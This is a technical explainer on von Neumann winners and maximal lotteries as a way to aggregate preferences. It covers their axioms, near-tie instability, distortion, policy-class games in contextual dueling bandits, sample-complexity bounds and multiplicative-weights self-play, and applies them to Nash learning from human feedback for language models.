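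Reinforcement rules out other ways of using the margins. If the game used the cube of each margin as its payoff, the rule would still be composition-consistent, but it would fail reinforcement because the cube of an average generally differs from the average of the cubes.

The original theorem describes an electorate only by the share of voters with each ranking. Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, proved it for electorates with a finite number of voters, using a weaker continuity condition. Their version needs an infinite supply of possible options, even though each election has only finitely many. If the supply contains only five options, for example, another rule can satisfy both axioms while sometimes also accepting lotteries that are not von Neumann winners. Any such rule still comes close to selecting only von Neumann winners.

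By the theorem, anyone who wants both axioms to hold for every possible electorate has to accept the von Neumann winner, but one can reject either axiom. The von Neumann winner also fails a stronger form of reinforcement, which requires the merged group to accept exactly the lotteries that both groups accept. For example, the three voters of the original cycle could merge with three voters who hold the reverse rankings. Each group alone accepts only the even lottery over A, B and C, but in the merged group every pair ties, so every lottery is acceptable.

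### Is it acceptable to choose by lot?

The von Neumann winner's guarantee holds on average over random draws, which may be of little use to a committee choosing one site for a hospital. The committee will build only once, and the draw could pick a site that most residents like less than another. Choosing at random also makes the decision hard to justify to those who lose. Pásztor and colleagues raise a similar objection for language models, where users may need consistent and reliable answers.

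The alternatives have the same defect. When there is no Condorcet winner and no tie, whichever option the committee picks, at random or not, a majority prefers another. A fixed choice also lets an opponent prepare for it. How much this matters depends on the margins. In the earlier cycle with margins of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, always choosing a wins 40% of duels against c, which might be acceptable in exchange for predictability. If every duel in the cycle has a certain outcome, any fixed choice loses every duel against one of the other options.

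The von Neumann winner also randomises only when there is no Condorcet winner. Brandl and colleagues admit that lotteries would be "highly controversial" in an important political election, but such elections usually seem to have a Condorcet winner. They cite Gehrlein and Lepelley's review of 37 empirical studies, which concluded that cycles are possible but probably not widespread. In Brandt and Seedig's simulations with 15 voters whose preferences had a spatial structure, a Condorcet winner existed 98% of the time with three alternatives and 59% of the time with 50.

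Lotteries are easier to accept when the choice recurs, as when colleagues decide where to have lunch every day or a radio station picks the next song. Each option's probability can then serve as its share of the time. A search engine answers so many queries that its average performance matters most. The objection still applies to the hospital, where the committee may reasonably prefer a fixed option whose worst defeat is small.

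### Should a bare majority take everything?

With two options, the von Neumann winner puts all its probability on the one that 51% of people prefer. If the same 49% are in the minority on every question, they never get what they want, and this gets worse as more questions are decided. Random dictatorship, which picks the favorite of a randomly chosen person, would choose the two options with probabilities of 51% and 49%, which looks fairer.

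Proportionality also has drawbacks. Random dictatorship gives some probability to every option that anybody ranks first, even if everyone else ranks it last, and none to a compromise that everyone ranks second. Brandl and colleagues also cite a 1977 comparison by Fishburn and Gehrlein, in which majority rule between two options led to higher expected voter satisfaction than the proportional rule. However, voters never gain by misreporting their preferences under random dictatorship, while the von Neumann winner guarantees this only when there is a Condorcet winner.

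A learner that sees only duels also can't work out what share of people rank each option first, because the preference matrix doesn't contain that information. Suppose half the population ranks A over B over C and the other half ranks C over B over A. Every pair ties, so all margins are 0. The margins are also 0 in a population where all six possible rankings are equally common. But nobody ranks B first in the first population, while a third of people do in the second. A rule that assigns probability in proportion to first choices would have to treat these populations differently, but duels judged by random users can't tell them apart, however many are run. Proportional outcomes therefore require other information, such as full rankings or a record of which user made each comparison.

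### Near-ties

The von Neumann winner's weights can jump when two options tie, as in the earlier cycle where a beats b by 0.6 and b beats c by 0.2. The table shows the weights as c's margin over a falls from positive to negative. Its last column shows a's weight under a remedy described below.

| c's margin over a | Weight of a | Weight of b | Weight of c | Weight of a with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
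| 0.2 | 20% | 20% | 60% | 24% |
| 0.1 | 22% | 11% | 67% | 29% |
| 0.01 | 25% | 1% | 74% | 45% |
| 0 | 25% to 100% | 0% | the rest | 50% |
| -0.01 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 55% |
| -0.1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Changing one margin by 0.02, or one percentage point in the chance of winning, raises option a's share of the draws from 25% to 100%. The margin estimated from n duels has a standard error of about 1/√n when the options are nearly even, so a learner would need about 40,000 duels to reduce that error to 0.005. Until then, random variation in the data may determine whether users see option c most of the time or never.

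Choosing the slightly weaker of two nearly tied options loses few extra duels, as the previous section explained, but it can matter in other ways. If a and c are two companies' products, or answers that take opposite sides of a political question, people will notice the switch even if the two are nearly tied.

Any Condorcet-consistent rule must jump somewhere, because with two options it has to give an option probability 0 when it narrowly loses and probability 1 when it narrowly wins. Avoiding jumps therefore means giving up Condorcet-consistency, at least near ties. Ma and colleagues do this by adding a penalty to the game that is larger for more concentrated distributions. They prove that if the penalty is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere, the equilibrium is unique. The equilibrium then changes at most in proportion to the change in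 the margins.

The last column of the table uses one such penalty, 0.05 times the sum of the squared probabilities. With this penalty, the weight of a moves from 45% to 55% where it previously jumped from 25% to 100%. But a now gets all the probability only when it beats c by at least 0.1. In the original cycle, where c beats a by 0.2, the penalised distribution loses to c by about 0.016. The problem with duplicates also returns, because splitting probability between two copies incurs a smaller penalty than putting it all on one. When a and c tie, a has a weight of 50%, but adding a copy of a raises the total for the two copies to 67%.

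### Is it a good aim for training language models?

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which fits a score to people's comparisons of answers and then trains the model to produce high-scoring answers. Nash learning from human feedback instead aims for the von Neumann winner of the same comparisons. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) argues for this change from the axioms.

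Their argument relies on an earlier result by Siththaranjan and colleagues that RLHF in effect selects the Borda winner. Suppose two of five people rank red over green over blue, and the other three rank blue over red over green. The Borda count gives two points for a first place and one for a second, so red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2. RLHF would favour red, even though three of the five rank blue first. Without green, blue would win. The von Neumann winner is blue in both cases.

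Maura-Rivero and colleagues treat each prompt as a separate election over all possible answers up to some length. They assume strict preferences and, in this example, ignore the usual penalty for moving away from the original model. Under those assumptions, the training objective leads to a von Neumann winner, but it is less clear that blue is the better answer. Everyone ranks red first or second, while two people rank blue last. If a first choice is worth 1 to each person, a second choice 0.5 and a last choice 0, red has an average value of 0.7 and blue 0.6.

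Pásztor and colleagues point out another weakness of RLHF. When preferences cycle, its result depends on which pairs the annotators compare. If A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, but the annotators never compare C with A, the fitted scores put A first. Leaving out a different pair can put B or C first. The von Neumann winner does not depend on how often each pair appears in the data, as long as every margin can be estimated.

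#### How much average welfare can it lose?

The colour example suggests measuring how satisfied people are on average. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) define a method's distortion as the highest possible average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, for the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case, the method achieves half the average utility that was possible.

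In their model, each user has a utility u(x) between 0 and 1 for each answer x. A user prefers x to y with probability 1/(1 + e^(-β(u(x) - u(y)))), where β measures how reliably people choose the answer they value more. At β = 0 they choose at random, and at a high β even a modest difference in utility makes the choice nearly certain. The main results assume unlimited comparisons and apply to one prompt at a time.

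The distortion of the von Neumann winner is about β/2 when β is large, and no method can guarantee a lower distortion if each user makes only one comparison. With more comparisons per user, the same limit applies to every method that meets a weak condition on how it treats options that lose to all others. The Borda winner's distortion is at least about β and at most a constant times β². For β = 5, the exact lower bound for the best method is about 2.5, so even that method can achieve only 40% of the highest possible average utility in some cases.

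More reliable choices make the guarantee worse because they make it harder to tell how strongly people feel. Suppose that β = 5, that 40% of users value x at 1 and y at 0, and that the other 60% value y at 0.5 and x at 0. The first group cares twice as much about its favorite but chooses it only slightly more often, about 99% of the time compared with 92% for the second group. Overall, y wins 56% of duels and is the von Neumann winner, although its average utility is 0.3 and that of x is 0.4.

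The gap between the methods grows when the trained model has to stay close to the original, as it usually does. The distortion of Nash learning stays at about β/2, while that of RLHF can grow exponentially with β, or even be unlimited if the two answers in each comparison are not drawn independently. Gölz and colleagues therefore defend the von Neumann winner without relying on the voting axioms, but their argument concerns the worst case. In particular populations, such as the one with the colours, the Borda winner can do better, and a minority can do badly even when the average is high.

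#### Can it reflect the range of preferences?

Some researchers want a model to match preferences, so that if 70% of people prefer one of two answers, the model gives that answer 70% of the time. The von Neumann winner would give it every time. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025) proves that no smooth transformation of the preference probabilities into the game's payoffs, such as one that flattens large margins, can achieve exact matching in general. The paper leaves open what happens when training adds a penalty like the one RLHF uses.

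The same paper shows that a broad class of transformations preserves both Condorcet-consistency and Smith-consistency. Smith-consistency requires the model to choose only from the Smith set, the smallest group of options that all beat everything outside the group. Neither property depends on getting the exact size of each margin right, although reinforcement does. However, Smith-consistency requires the preference model to satisfy P(b,a) = -P(a,b), which several models in current use don't guarantee. For instance, a model that favours whichever answer comes first can violate it.

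#### What if one player moves first?

In December 2025, Pásztor and colleagues proposed an alternative that avoids the lottery. They turn the duel into a Stackelberg game, in which a leader gives an answer and a follower sees it and tries to beat it. Since the follower sees the actual answer and not just the probabilities, the leader gains nothing by randomising. Without penalties, the game always has a solution in which both players make fixed choices.

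In the population with shares of 45%, 30% and 25%, A's only defeat is by 0.10, against C, while B and C each have a defeat of at least 0.40. The leader therefore always chooses A, whereas the von Neumann winner draws A half the time. The leader is following the minimax voting rule, which has the serious weakness that it can choose an option that loses to all the others. Suppose a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by 0.5, and all three beat d by 0.1. The leader chooses d because its worst defeat is only 0.1. The von Neumann winner mixes a, b and c equally and beats d. The rule also fails independence of clones. If a, b and c are versions of a single option, that option loses when all three are listed but would have won if only one had been.

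The proposal is more convincing when users can ask for another answer. Suppose three equally common types of user form the usual cycle, and one of them wants A. Independent draws from the von Neumann winner produce A with probability 33% on the first attempt, 56% within two attempts and 70% within three. The follower always responds with the option that beats the previous answer, so it moves around the cycle and reaches A with probability 67% within two attempts and 100% within three. This assumes that the model has learned the population's preferences correctly and that they form a simple cycle.

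Pásztor and colleagues tested the idea on a language model with half a billion parameters, judging its answers with a preference model fitted to the HelpSteer2 ratings. Against a model trained by Nash learning, the leader's answers won about half the time and the follower's won 59% of the time. The follower saw a first attempt before answering, but the Nash-trained model did no better when asked to improve its own answers, so the training seems to have made the difference. In a second experiment, with a model of eight billion parameters, the follower again did better than the leader on a test of general preference, but it followed 62% of the instructions that a program can check, compared with the leader's 72%.

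## What changes when whole policies compete?

So far each option has been a single action, such as one ranking or one answer. But no single ranking suits every query. A search engine needs a policy, a rule that maps each context (the query, and perhaps what the engine knows about the user) to an action. Dudík and colleagues bring policies into the theory by treating each one as an option in its own right. To hold a duel between two policies π and ρ, draw a random context x, look up the actions π(x) and ρ(x), and let those two actions duel. The expected margin is

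M(π,ρ) = E[P(π(x),ρ(x))],

where E stands for the average over contexts and over the preference matrix P. The matrix can vary even within one context, since two users who type the same query may want different things.

The learner chooses from a policy class Π, and M has one row and one column for each policy in the class. Since P(b,a) = -P(a,b) in every context, M(ρ,π) = -M(π,ρ). M is therefore also a preference matrix, so it has a von Neumann winner, which is a distribution over policies. This winner may lose to policies outside Π.

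### A cycle caused by the policy class

Suppose three contexts are equally likely. The first ranks the actions A over B over C, the second B over C over A, and the third C over A over B. Within a context, the higher-ranked action always wins. The policy "always A" then beats "always B" in the first and third contexts and loses to it in the second, so its margin is (1 - 1 + 1)/3 = 1/3. Similarly, "always B" beats "always C" and "always C" beats "always A", each by 1/3. The three constant policies form a cycle, and the von Neumann winner among them plays each with probability 1/3. Their margins form the same matrix as in the three-voter example, with contexts in place of voters.

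Now add a policy called "top", which takes the highest-ranked action in each context:

| Margin of row over column | always A | always B | always C | top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always A | 0 | 1/3 | -1/3 | -2/3 |
| always B | -1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | -2/3 |
| always C | 1/3 | -1/3 | 0 | -2/3 |
| top | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 |

The new policy, "top", ties with "always A" in the first context and beats it in the other two, for a margin of 2/3. It has the same margin against the other two constant policies, so it is a Condorcet winner and the only von Neumann winner. The preferences haven't changed, and they are transitive within each context. The cycle appeared because a constant policy can't respond to the context.

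No constant policy can beat the even mixture of constant policies, but that mixture wins only one duel in six against "top". A von Neumann winner of a poor class can therefore be a poor policy.

A class can be free of the cycle without containing "top". Suppose each policy must take the same action in the second and third contexts but can take a different one in the first. In the first context, A is best. Across the other two, C always beats A and ties with B on average. The policy that takes A in the first context and C in the others therefore beats or ties every policy in this class, so the learner doesn't need to randomise.

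The same thing can happen without any contexts if the policies are random. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) shows this by treating the three nontransitive dice from earlier as the only available policies. A policy that always gives 9 would never lose, but none of the dice can do that.

Dudík and colleagues expected that a Condorcet winner, a single policy that beats every other, would be even less likely to exist in a large and diverse policy class than among search rankers. That is plausible for many classes, but size alone doesn't determine whether there is a winner. In the example, enlarging the class created one.

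### What happens if every mapping is available

If the class contains every mapping from contexts to actions, the large game over policies splits into one small game per context. In the example, the class has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 policies, and "top" beats the other 26.

To see why, take a distribution W over policies, and let W(a|x) be the total probability of the policies that choose action a in context x. Let Pₓ be the average preference matrix in context x, and D(x) the probability of that context. The expected margin of W against an opposing policy ρ is

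Σₓ D(x) Σₐ W(a|x)Pₓ(a,ρ(x)).

The strongest opponent minimizes this sum. Because every mapping is available, it can use the most damaging reply in each context separately. That reply holds W to a margin of at most 0 in the context, since no distribution can guarantee more. With these replies, the sum can reach 0 only if every term is 0. So W is a von Neumann winner of M exactly when its action probabilities in each context that can occur are a von Neumann winner of that context's matrix.

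Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, use this split to combine the preferences of several groups of users. They average the groups' margins in each context, solve one small game per context, and show that the combined result is an approximate winner of the matrix over all policies. The split also requires both players to see the context. *Pessimistic Minimax Learning for Public-Private Information Games under Unilateral Coverage* (2026) studies games in which each player also has private information. These games split only along the part of the context both players see, and the value of the whole game is the average of the parts' values.

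If every context has a Condorcet winner, the best policy chooses that winner in each context, as Pásztor and colleagues note. No policy is a Condorcet winner if even one context lacks one (ignoring ties). Whatever action a policy takes in that context, some other action beats it, so a policy that takes the better action there and is otherwise identical beats the first.

With many contexts, there is very likely no Condorcet winner among policies. Suppose each context has three actions and an independent 6% chance of a cycle, the share for random populations in the first section. With 100 contexts, the chance that none has a cycle is about 0.2%. But the von Neumann winner still makes a fixed choice in the 94 or so contexts without a cycle and randomises only in the rest. The absence of a Condorcet winner among policies therefore doesn't show how much a good policy needs to randomise.

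### How a restricted class couples the contexts

With a restricted class, the opponent can't choose its reply in each context separately. If it is limited to constant policies, it can play A in the first context only by playing A in the other two as well. The even mixture over "always A", "always B" and "always C" loses to A by 2/3 in the first context, and to some action by the same margin in each of the others. The mixture is not a von Neumann winner in any context, but no constant policy can exploit its weaknesses in all three at once.

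The winner among the constant policies also depends on how often each context occurs, whereas with every mapping available, a context's frequency doesn't affect the best choice there, as long as the context can occur. If the three contexts have probabilities of 45%, 30% and 25%, the margins are those of the earlier population with the same shares, and the winner gives 50% to "always A", 10% to "always B" and 40% to "always C". The even mixture, which was unbeaten when the contexts were equally common, now loses to "always A" by 0.10. A policy chosen from a restricted class is therefore worth rechecking when the mix of queries changes, even if nobody's preferences have changed.

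One also can't tell from the matrix of a restricted class whether preferences within the contexts are cyclic. Suppose there are two equally likely contexts. In the first, A always beats B, B always beats C and C always beats A. In the second, all three results are reversed. Averaged over both contexts, every pair of constant policies ties, so "always A" is a von Neumann winner among constant policies. But a policy that plays C in the first context and B in the second would beat it every time.

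### Replacing a mixture with one stochastic policy

A von Neumann winner of M is a distribution over policies. The learner can play it as a single stochastic policy, which assigns probabilities to actions in each context, instead of storing many policies and drawing one for each duel. *Taming the Monster* (2014), a paper on bandit problems with ordinary rewards, points out that drawing a policy from a mixture and following it is equivalent to drawing action a with the total probability of the policies that choose a in the current context. That total is the W(a|x) defined above.

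The replacement works because each duel takes place in one context and its result depends only on the actions chosen there. In the formula for the expected margin, W appears only through W(a|x), so two mixtures with the same action probabilities in every context have the same expected margin against every opponent.

Different mixtures of policies can amount to the same randomized policy. With two contexts and two actions, drawing "always A" or "always B" with equal probability gives each action a 50% chance in both contexts. So does drawing "A in the first, B in the second" or "B in the first, A in the second" with equal probability. If one of these mixtures is a von Neumann winner of M, so is the other, even though they have no policy in common.

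The equivalence requires a fresh draw for every duel. If the learner draws "always A" once and keeps it, its average chance of winning, calculated before the draw, is the same. But an opponent who has watched a few rounds can then switch to "always C". Users would notice too, because they would always get A instead of getting it a third of the time.

Conversely, any stochastic policy can be turned into a mixture of deterministic ones if every mapping is available. *Bypassing the Monster* (2020) does this by drawing an action independently in each context, so the probability of a mapping is the product of the probabilities of its actions. With a restricted class this may be impossible, and *PAC-Bayesian Offline Contextual Bandits With Guarantees* (2022) notes that it depends on how rich the class is. For example, a mixture of constant policies has the same action probabilities in every context,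 so it cannot play A more often in the first context than in the second.

Research on language models mostly starts from stochastic policies, because a model already assigns probabilities to its possible answers. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines the preference between two policies as an average over prompts, just as M does, and allows all possible policies. A real model, however, is a network of a given size. The existence proof guarantees a mixture of such networks but not a single one, because the averaged probabilities of two networks generally don't match those of any single network of the same size. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026), which works with a restricted class, assumes that the class contains the equilibrium policy.

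### How many policies there are

With K actions and n contexts, there are K constant policies and Kⁿ mappings in total, because each context allows K choices. If a context consists of 20 yes-or-no features of a query, there are 2²⁰ contexts, or about a million. With ten actions, the number of mappings is a one followed by about a million zeros.

Decision trees lie between these extremes. A tree of depth 3 that tests one feature at each branching point has seven tests and eight leaves. With 20 features and ten actions, there are 20⁷ × 10⁸ such trees, or about 10¹⁷, including duplicates. Their matrix M would have more than 10³⁴ entries. At depth 6, with 63 tests and 64 leaves, there are about 10¹⁴⁶ trees.

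If b bits are enough to specify any policy in a class, the class has at most 2ᵇ members. A small network with 10,000 parameters of 16 bits each has up to 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible settings, but the natural logarithm of that number is only about 111,000. Dudík and colleagues observe that for finite classes, the number of bits needed to describe a policy is usually about proportional to ln|Π|, so one can think of the logarithm as the length of a policy's description.

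### Why data are not the obstacle

There are 10³⁴ pairs of depth-3 trees, which is too many to hold even one duel for each. But the learner doesn't have to test each pair separately, because one duel between two actions is evidence about every pair of policies that would have chosen those actions.

Dudík and colleagues collect data by choosing actions at random. In each round, a context arrives and the learner picks two actions, a and b, uniformly at random, so each of the K² ordered pairs has probability 1/K². The outcome r is 1 if a wins and -1 if b wins. The learner then writes K²r in entry (a,b) of a matrix whose other entries are zero. Nearly all the entries are wrong in any one round, but the estimate is unbiased, meaning that each entry's expected value is correct. Entry (a,b) is filled with probability 1/K², and multiplying by K² makes up for the rounds in which it is zero, so its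 expected value is (1/K²) × K²P(a,b) = P(a,b).

To estimate M(π,ρ), the learner checks which actions π and ρ would have chosen in the context of each of its m recorded duels. If the duel was between those two actions, in that order, it counts as K²r, and otherwise as 0. The estimate is the average over all m duels. In the three-context example, K² is 9. If A beats B in the first context, the duel counts as 9 towards the estimates for "always A" against "always B" and for "top" against "always B", and as 0 towards the estimate for "always C" against "always A".

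How large must m be? A single duel contributes K² or -K² with probability 1/K² and otherwise 0, so its variance is at most K⁴/K² = K². Bernstein's inequality limits how far an average of independent values is likely to stray from its mean, given their variance and range. For small ε, it implies that one entry of M is off by more than ε with a probability of at most about

2e^(-mε²/(2K²)).

The variance matters because the large values are rare. An inequality that used only the range, from -K² to K², would require a number of duels proportional to K⁴.

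All |Π|² entries have to be accurate at once, because the winner has to hold up against every policy. The estimates come from the same duels, so their errors are related in complicated ways, but the union bound avoids this difficulty. It says that the probability of at least one failure is no greater than the sum of the separate probabilities, however the failures are related. Here the sum is |Π|² times the expression above. For the total risk to be at most δ, it is enough to have about

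m = (2K²/ε²) × (2 ln|Π| + ln(2/δ))

duels, which is the order (K²/ε²) ln(|Π|/δ) that Dudík and colleagues prove. The logarithm appears because each entry's risk of failure shrinks exponentially as m grows. Squaring the number of policies therefore only about doubles the number of duels, whereas halving ε quadruples it.

The next table applies the formula to the classes counted above, with ten actions, an accuracy of ε = 0.1 and a 5% risk of failure:

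| Policy class | Number of policies | ln\|Π\| | Duels that suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant policies | 10 | 2.3 | 170,000 |
| Trees of depth 3 | 10¹⁷ | 39 | 1.6 million |
| Trees of depth 6 | 10¹⁴⁶ | 336 | 14 million |
| Network with 10,000 parameters | up to 2¹⁶⁰'⁰⁰⁰ | 111,000 | 4.4 billion |
| Every mapping | 10^1,048,576 | 2.4 million | 97 billion |

Going from ten policies to 10¹⁷ requires only about ten times as many duels. A large search engine could collect data for the first three classes fairly quickly. These numbers are upper bounds that hold for any preferences, so fewer duels may be enough in practice.

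As with small matrices, an accurate estimate of M is enough to find an approximate winner. The guarantee here is within 2ε instead of ε, because the estimated margins of π over ρ and of ρ over π come from different duels and needn't cancel. For ε = 0.1, the distribution with the best guarantee in the estimated matrix wins at least 40% of duels against any policy in the class. If the learner instead writes half of K²r in entry (a,b) and the negative of that in entry (b,a), the margins cancel, the variance falls by half, and the guaranteed win rate rises to 45%. The computing time needed to find that winner is a separate question from the number of duels.

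Choosing actions at random throughout data collection is wasteful, because the learner keeps testing actions already found to be bad. Dudík and colleagues also describe an adaptive method that needs only about K ln(|Π|/δ)/ε² duels, but its running time is proportional to the number of policies. They defend the random version because large companies' systems often can't change how they explore as data come in.

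#### The price of allowing every mapping

The last row of the table shows why one would restrict the class even though this can create cycles. When the class includes every mapping, ln|Π| is the number of contexts times ln K, so the number of duels grows in proportion to the number of contexts. The 97 billion duels come to about 92,000 per context. What the learner finds out in one context doesn't help it in another, so if every query is new, it never learns anything useful.

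The result of Zhong and colleagues also requires data that grows at least in proportion to the number of contexts when all contexts are equally likely. The number itself appears in their error bound only inside a logarithm, but the bound also contains a coefficient for how well the recorded comparisons cover the relevant pairs of actions in each context. With equally likely contexts, this coefficient grows at least in proportion to their number.

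Saha and Krishnamurthy (2021), in *Efficient and Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits under Realizability*, compare two standards for a learner. Under the first, the learner's opponent is the single policy in Π that is best in hindsight. The learner can meet this standard in the long run whatever the preferences are, and can keep its total shortfall over T rounds to order √(KT ln|Π|). The second standard lets the opponent choose a new best response in every context, and no learner can meet it without an assumption about how preferences in different contexts are related. They assume realizability, meaning that the true mapping from contexts to preference matrices belongs to a class of functions that the learner knows.

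The learner can thus restrict either the policies or the preferences. Restricting the policies needs no assumption about users, but the winner is unbeaten only within the chosen class. Restricting the preferences gives a winner that no mapping can beat, provided the assumption about them is true. Ma and colleagues take an approach similar to the second when they compare AI agents. They estimate a preference matrix for each context and train a model to predict the winner from the context. Because they penalize concentrated distributions, contexts with similar matrices have similar winners, so it is reasonable to apply what the model learns in one context to another.

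#### When there are too many actions

The bound grows only logarithmically with the number of policies, but it grows with the square of the number of actions, K. The quadratic growth is harmless when a search engine chooses among ten rankings. For a language model, however, each possible answer is an action. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces and answers of just 20 pieces, K is about 10⁹⁴, and nearly all of those answers are gibberish. Duels between random answers are therefore useless, so the learner has to compare answers that a model would plausibly give, and it learns little about answers that the model rarely produces.

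## How does self-play find the winner, and what does each round cost?

Self-play is an alternative to linear programming in which two players approach a von Neumann winner by playing the preference game repeatedly, without either one solving the whole game. After each round, each player works out how every option would have done against the opponent's latest distribution, and moves probability towards the options that would have done well.

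The method works if both players have low regret. Suppose the first player draws from the distribution wₜ in round t and the second draws from uₜ. Option a would have earned the first player

gₜ(a) = Σ P(a,b)uₜ(b), summed over every option b,

which is its expected margin against uₜ. The first player's regret after T rounds is the total that the best single option would have earned, minus the total expected payoff of the distributions the player actually used. A learner has low regret if its regret divided by T goes to zero whatever the opponent does.

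### Why low regret leads to a winner

Suppose two learners play T rounds and each has regret at most εT. Let w̄ and ū be their average distributions over all rounds, and let v be the first player's average payoff.

1. No single option would have earned the first player more than v + ε per round. An option's average margin against u₁, u₂ and so on is the same as its margin against ū, so no option beats ū by more than v + ε.
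2. The second player's average payoff is -v. By the same argument, no option beats w̄ by more than -v + ε.
3. Since ū ties with itself, at least one option has a margin of 0 or more against it. Step 1 then gives v + ε ≥ 0, so -v is at most ε.
4. Putting this into step 2, no option beats w̄ by more than 2ε. The average strategy is an approximate winner to within 2ε.

One learner is enough because preferences are symmetric. Since P(b,a) = -P(a,b), an option is equally good for either player, so two players that start from the same distribution and follow the same rule get the same payoffs and stay identical. A single learner can therefore update against its own current distribution. Its payoff against itself is 0 in every round, so its regret is the total margin of the best option against it over all T rounds. Dividing this regret by T gives the best option's margin against the average strategy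 w̄, which is the exploitability of w̄.

The standard low-regret rule is multiplicative weights, which Freund and Schapire analysed for repeated games in 1999. It changes the probability of each option according to

wₜ₊₁(a) = wₜ(a) × e^(ηgₜ(a)) / Zₜ,

where η is a step size and Zₜ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Options that would have won gain weight, and options that would have lost keep a little, in case they become useful later.

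In self-play, the proof that this rule has low regret is short. Give each of N options a starting weight of 1 and leave out the division by Zₜ. After T rounds, the weight of option a is e^(ηTm), where m is its margin against w̄. The sum of the weights, however, can't grow fast. The payoffs in any round average to 0 under wₜ, because wₜ ties with itself, and for numbers between -1 and 1 that average to 0, the average of e^(ηg) is at most e^(η²/2). The sum after T rounds is therefore at most N × e^(Tη²/2). No single weight can exceed the sum, so

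m ≤ ln N/(ηT) + η/2.

A small step makes the first term large because the learner moves slowly away from its starting point, while a large step makes the second term large because the learner overshoots. The best choice, η = √(2 ln N/T), gives m ≤ √(2 ln N/T). This argument doesn't use the minimax theorem, so letting T grow gives a second proof that every preference matrix has a von Neumann winner.

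### Rock-paper-scissors by hand

Suppose the learner starts rock-paper-scissors with 50% rock, 25% paper and 25% scissors. If it started with equal probabilities, it would already be at the winner, and its probabilities would never change. Let η = ln 2, so that a payoff of 1 doubles a weight and a payoff of -1 halves it.

Against the starting distribution, rock averages 0, paper wins by 1/4 and scissors loses by 1/4. The learner multiplies the three weights by 1, 2^(1/4) ≈ 1.19 and 2^(-1/4) ≈ 0.84, which gives 0.5, 0.297 and 0.210. Dividing by their sum gives 49.6% rock, 29.5% paper and 20.9% scissors. In round 2, rock loses by 0.09, paper wins by 0.29 and scissors loses by 0.20, so the distribution becomes 46%, 36% and 18%. By round 4, paper has overtaken rock. The growing share of paper then makes scissors profitable, and the same thing happens again one move further on:

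| Round | Current rock / paper / scissors (%) | Best response wins by | Average so far (%) | Best response to the average wins by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 / 25 / 25 | 0.25 | 50 / 25 / 25 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 20 / 58 / 22 | 0.38 | 38 / 42 / 20 | 0.18 |
| 13 | 17 / 15 / 67 | 0.52 | 27 / 40 / 34 | 0.13 |
| 19 | 76 / 10 / 14 | 0.62 | 35 / 30 / 36 | 0.06 |

After 19 rounds, the current strategy has gone once around the circle and is easier to beat than it was at the start. But the average strategy over those rounds has come close to one third each, because the rounds with too much rock, too much paper and too much scissors largely cancel out.

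The outward drift is typical. Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026) explain it in *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?* by comparing the rule with a continuous-time version, which would circle the winner at a constant distance. A learner that moves in separate steps goes straight where the continuous path curves, so each step takes it slightly further from the winner. It ends up near the boundary, where some options have almost no probability.

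With three options, keeping a running average is easy. It is harder when each round's strategy is a large neural network, because playing the average means storing the network from every round and picking one at random. An update rule whose latest strategy converges to the winner would remove the need to store the earlier networks.

### Optimistic updates

Optimistic multiplicative weights replaces the payoff gₜ(a) in the update with 2gₜ(a) - gₜ₋₁(a). This is the latest payoff plus its change since the previous round, which is what the next payoff would be if it changed by the same amount again. When paper is still winning but by less each round, the optimistic rule slows the growth of paper's weight earlier than the plain rule does.

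In rock-paper-scissors, the optimistic rule makes the strategy spiral inward instead of outward. With the same start and step size, the best response to the current strategy wins by 0.19 in round 7, 0.08 in round 13 and 0.04 in round 19. By then the strategy is 32% rock, 36% paper and 31% scissors. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) notes that the average strategy also improves, with error shrinking in proportion to 1/T under the optimistic rule, compared with 1/√T in the bound for the plain rule.

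*Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, December 2025) gives a convergence rate for the latest strategy of one learner playing itself on a preference matrix. The theorem requires an equilibrium with full support, meaning a von Neumann winner that gives every option a positive probability. If there are several winners, the learner converges to the one nearest its starting point. When it starts with equal probabilities, that is the most evenly spread winner.

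The theorem describes two phases. During a burn-in phase the strategy may still swing back and forth. After that, its distance from the winner, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much two distributions differ), shrinks at least as fast as

e^(-cη²p³C²t),

where t counts the rounds after the burn-in, p is the winner's smallest probability and c is a constant that depends on how close η is to the largest step size allowed. The number C is small if some distributions far from any winner are nearly unbeaten, which makes it hard for the learner to notice that it is in the wrong place.

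Such convergence is called linear, and it achieves high accuracy in relatively few rounds. To reduce the exploitability from 0.1 to 0.001, a method with an error of order 1/√T needs 10,000 times as many rounds. With linear convergence, each tenfold reduction takes the same number of extra rounds.

Wei and colleagues had earlier proved a linear rate, but only for games with a single equilibrium and with far worse constants. According to Chen and colleagues, the earlier rate for N options contains the factor N^(-3/p) instead of p³. For the cycle with winning probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, that factor is about 0.00000007 instead of 0.008.

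The full-support condition is very restrictive, though. A matrix with a Condorcet winner fails it, because the only von Neumann winner then puts all its probability on that one option. In the random games of the second section, the support includes all 21 options with probability 1/2²⁰, about one in a million, and full support essentially never happens with an even number of options. The von Neumann winners among the search rankers never mixed more than five rankers. Any large policy class is likely to include some policies that no winner would use.

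Chen and colleagues tested the rule on matrices with ten options, most of which they had constructed to have a full-support equilibrium, and it converged linearly on all of them. The theoretical bound on the burn-in is much less encouraging. It contains the factor N²/p⁶, which is at least N⁸ because p can't exceed 1/N. For 100 options, that is at least 10¹⁶. Chen and colleagues believe that neither this bound nor the rate is tight.

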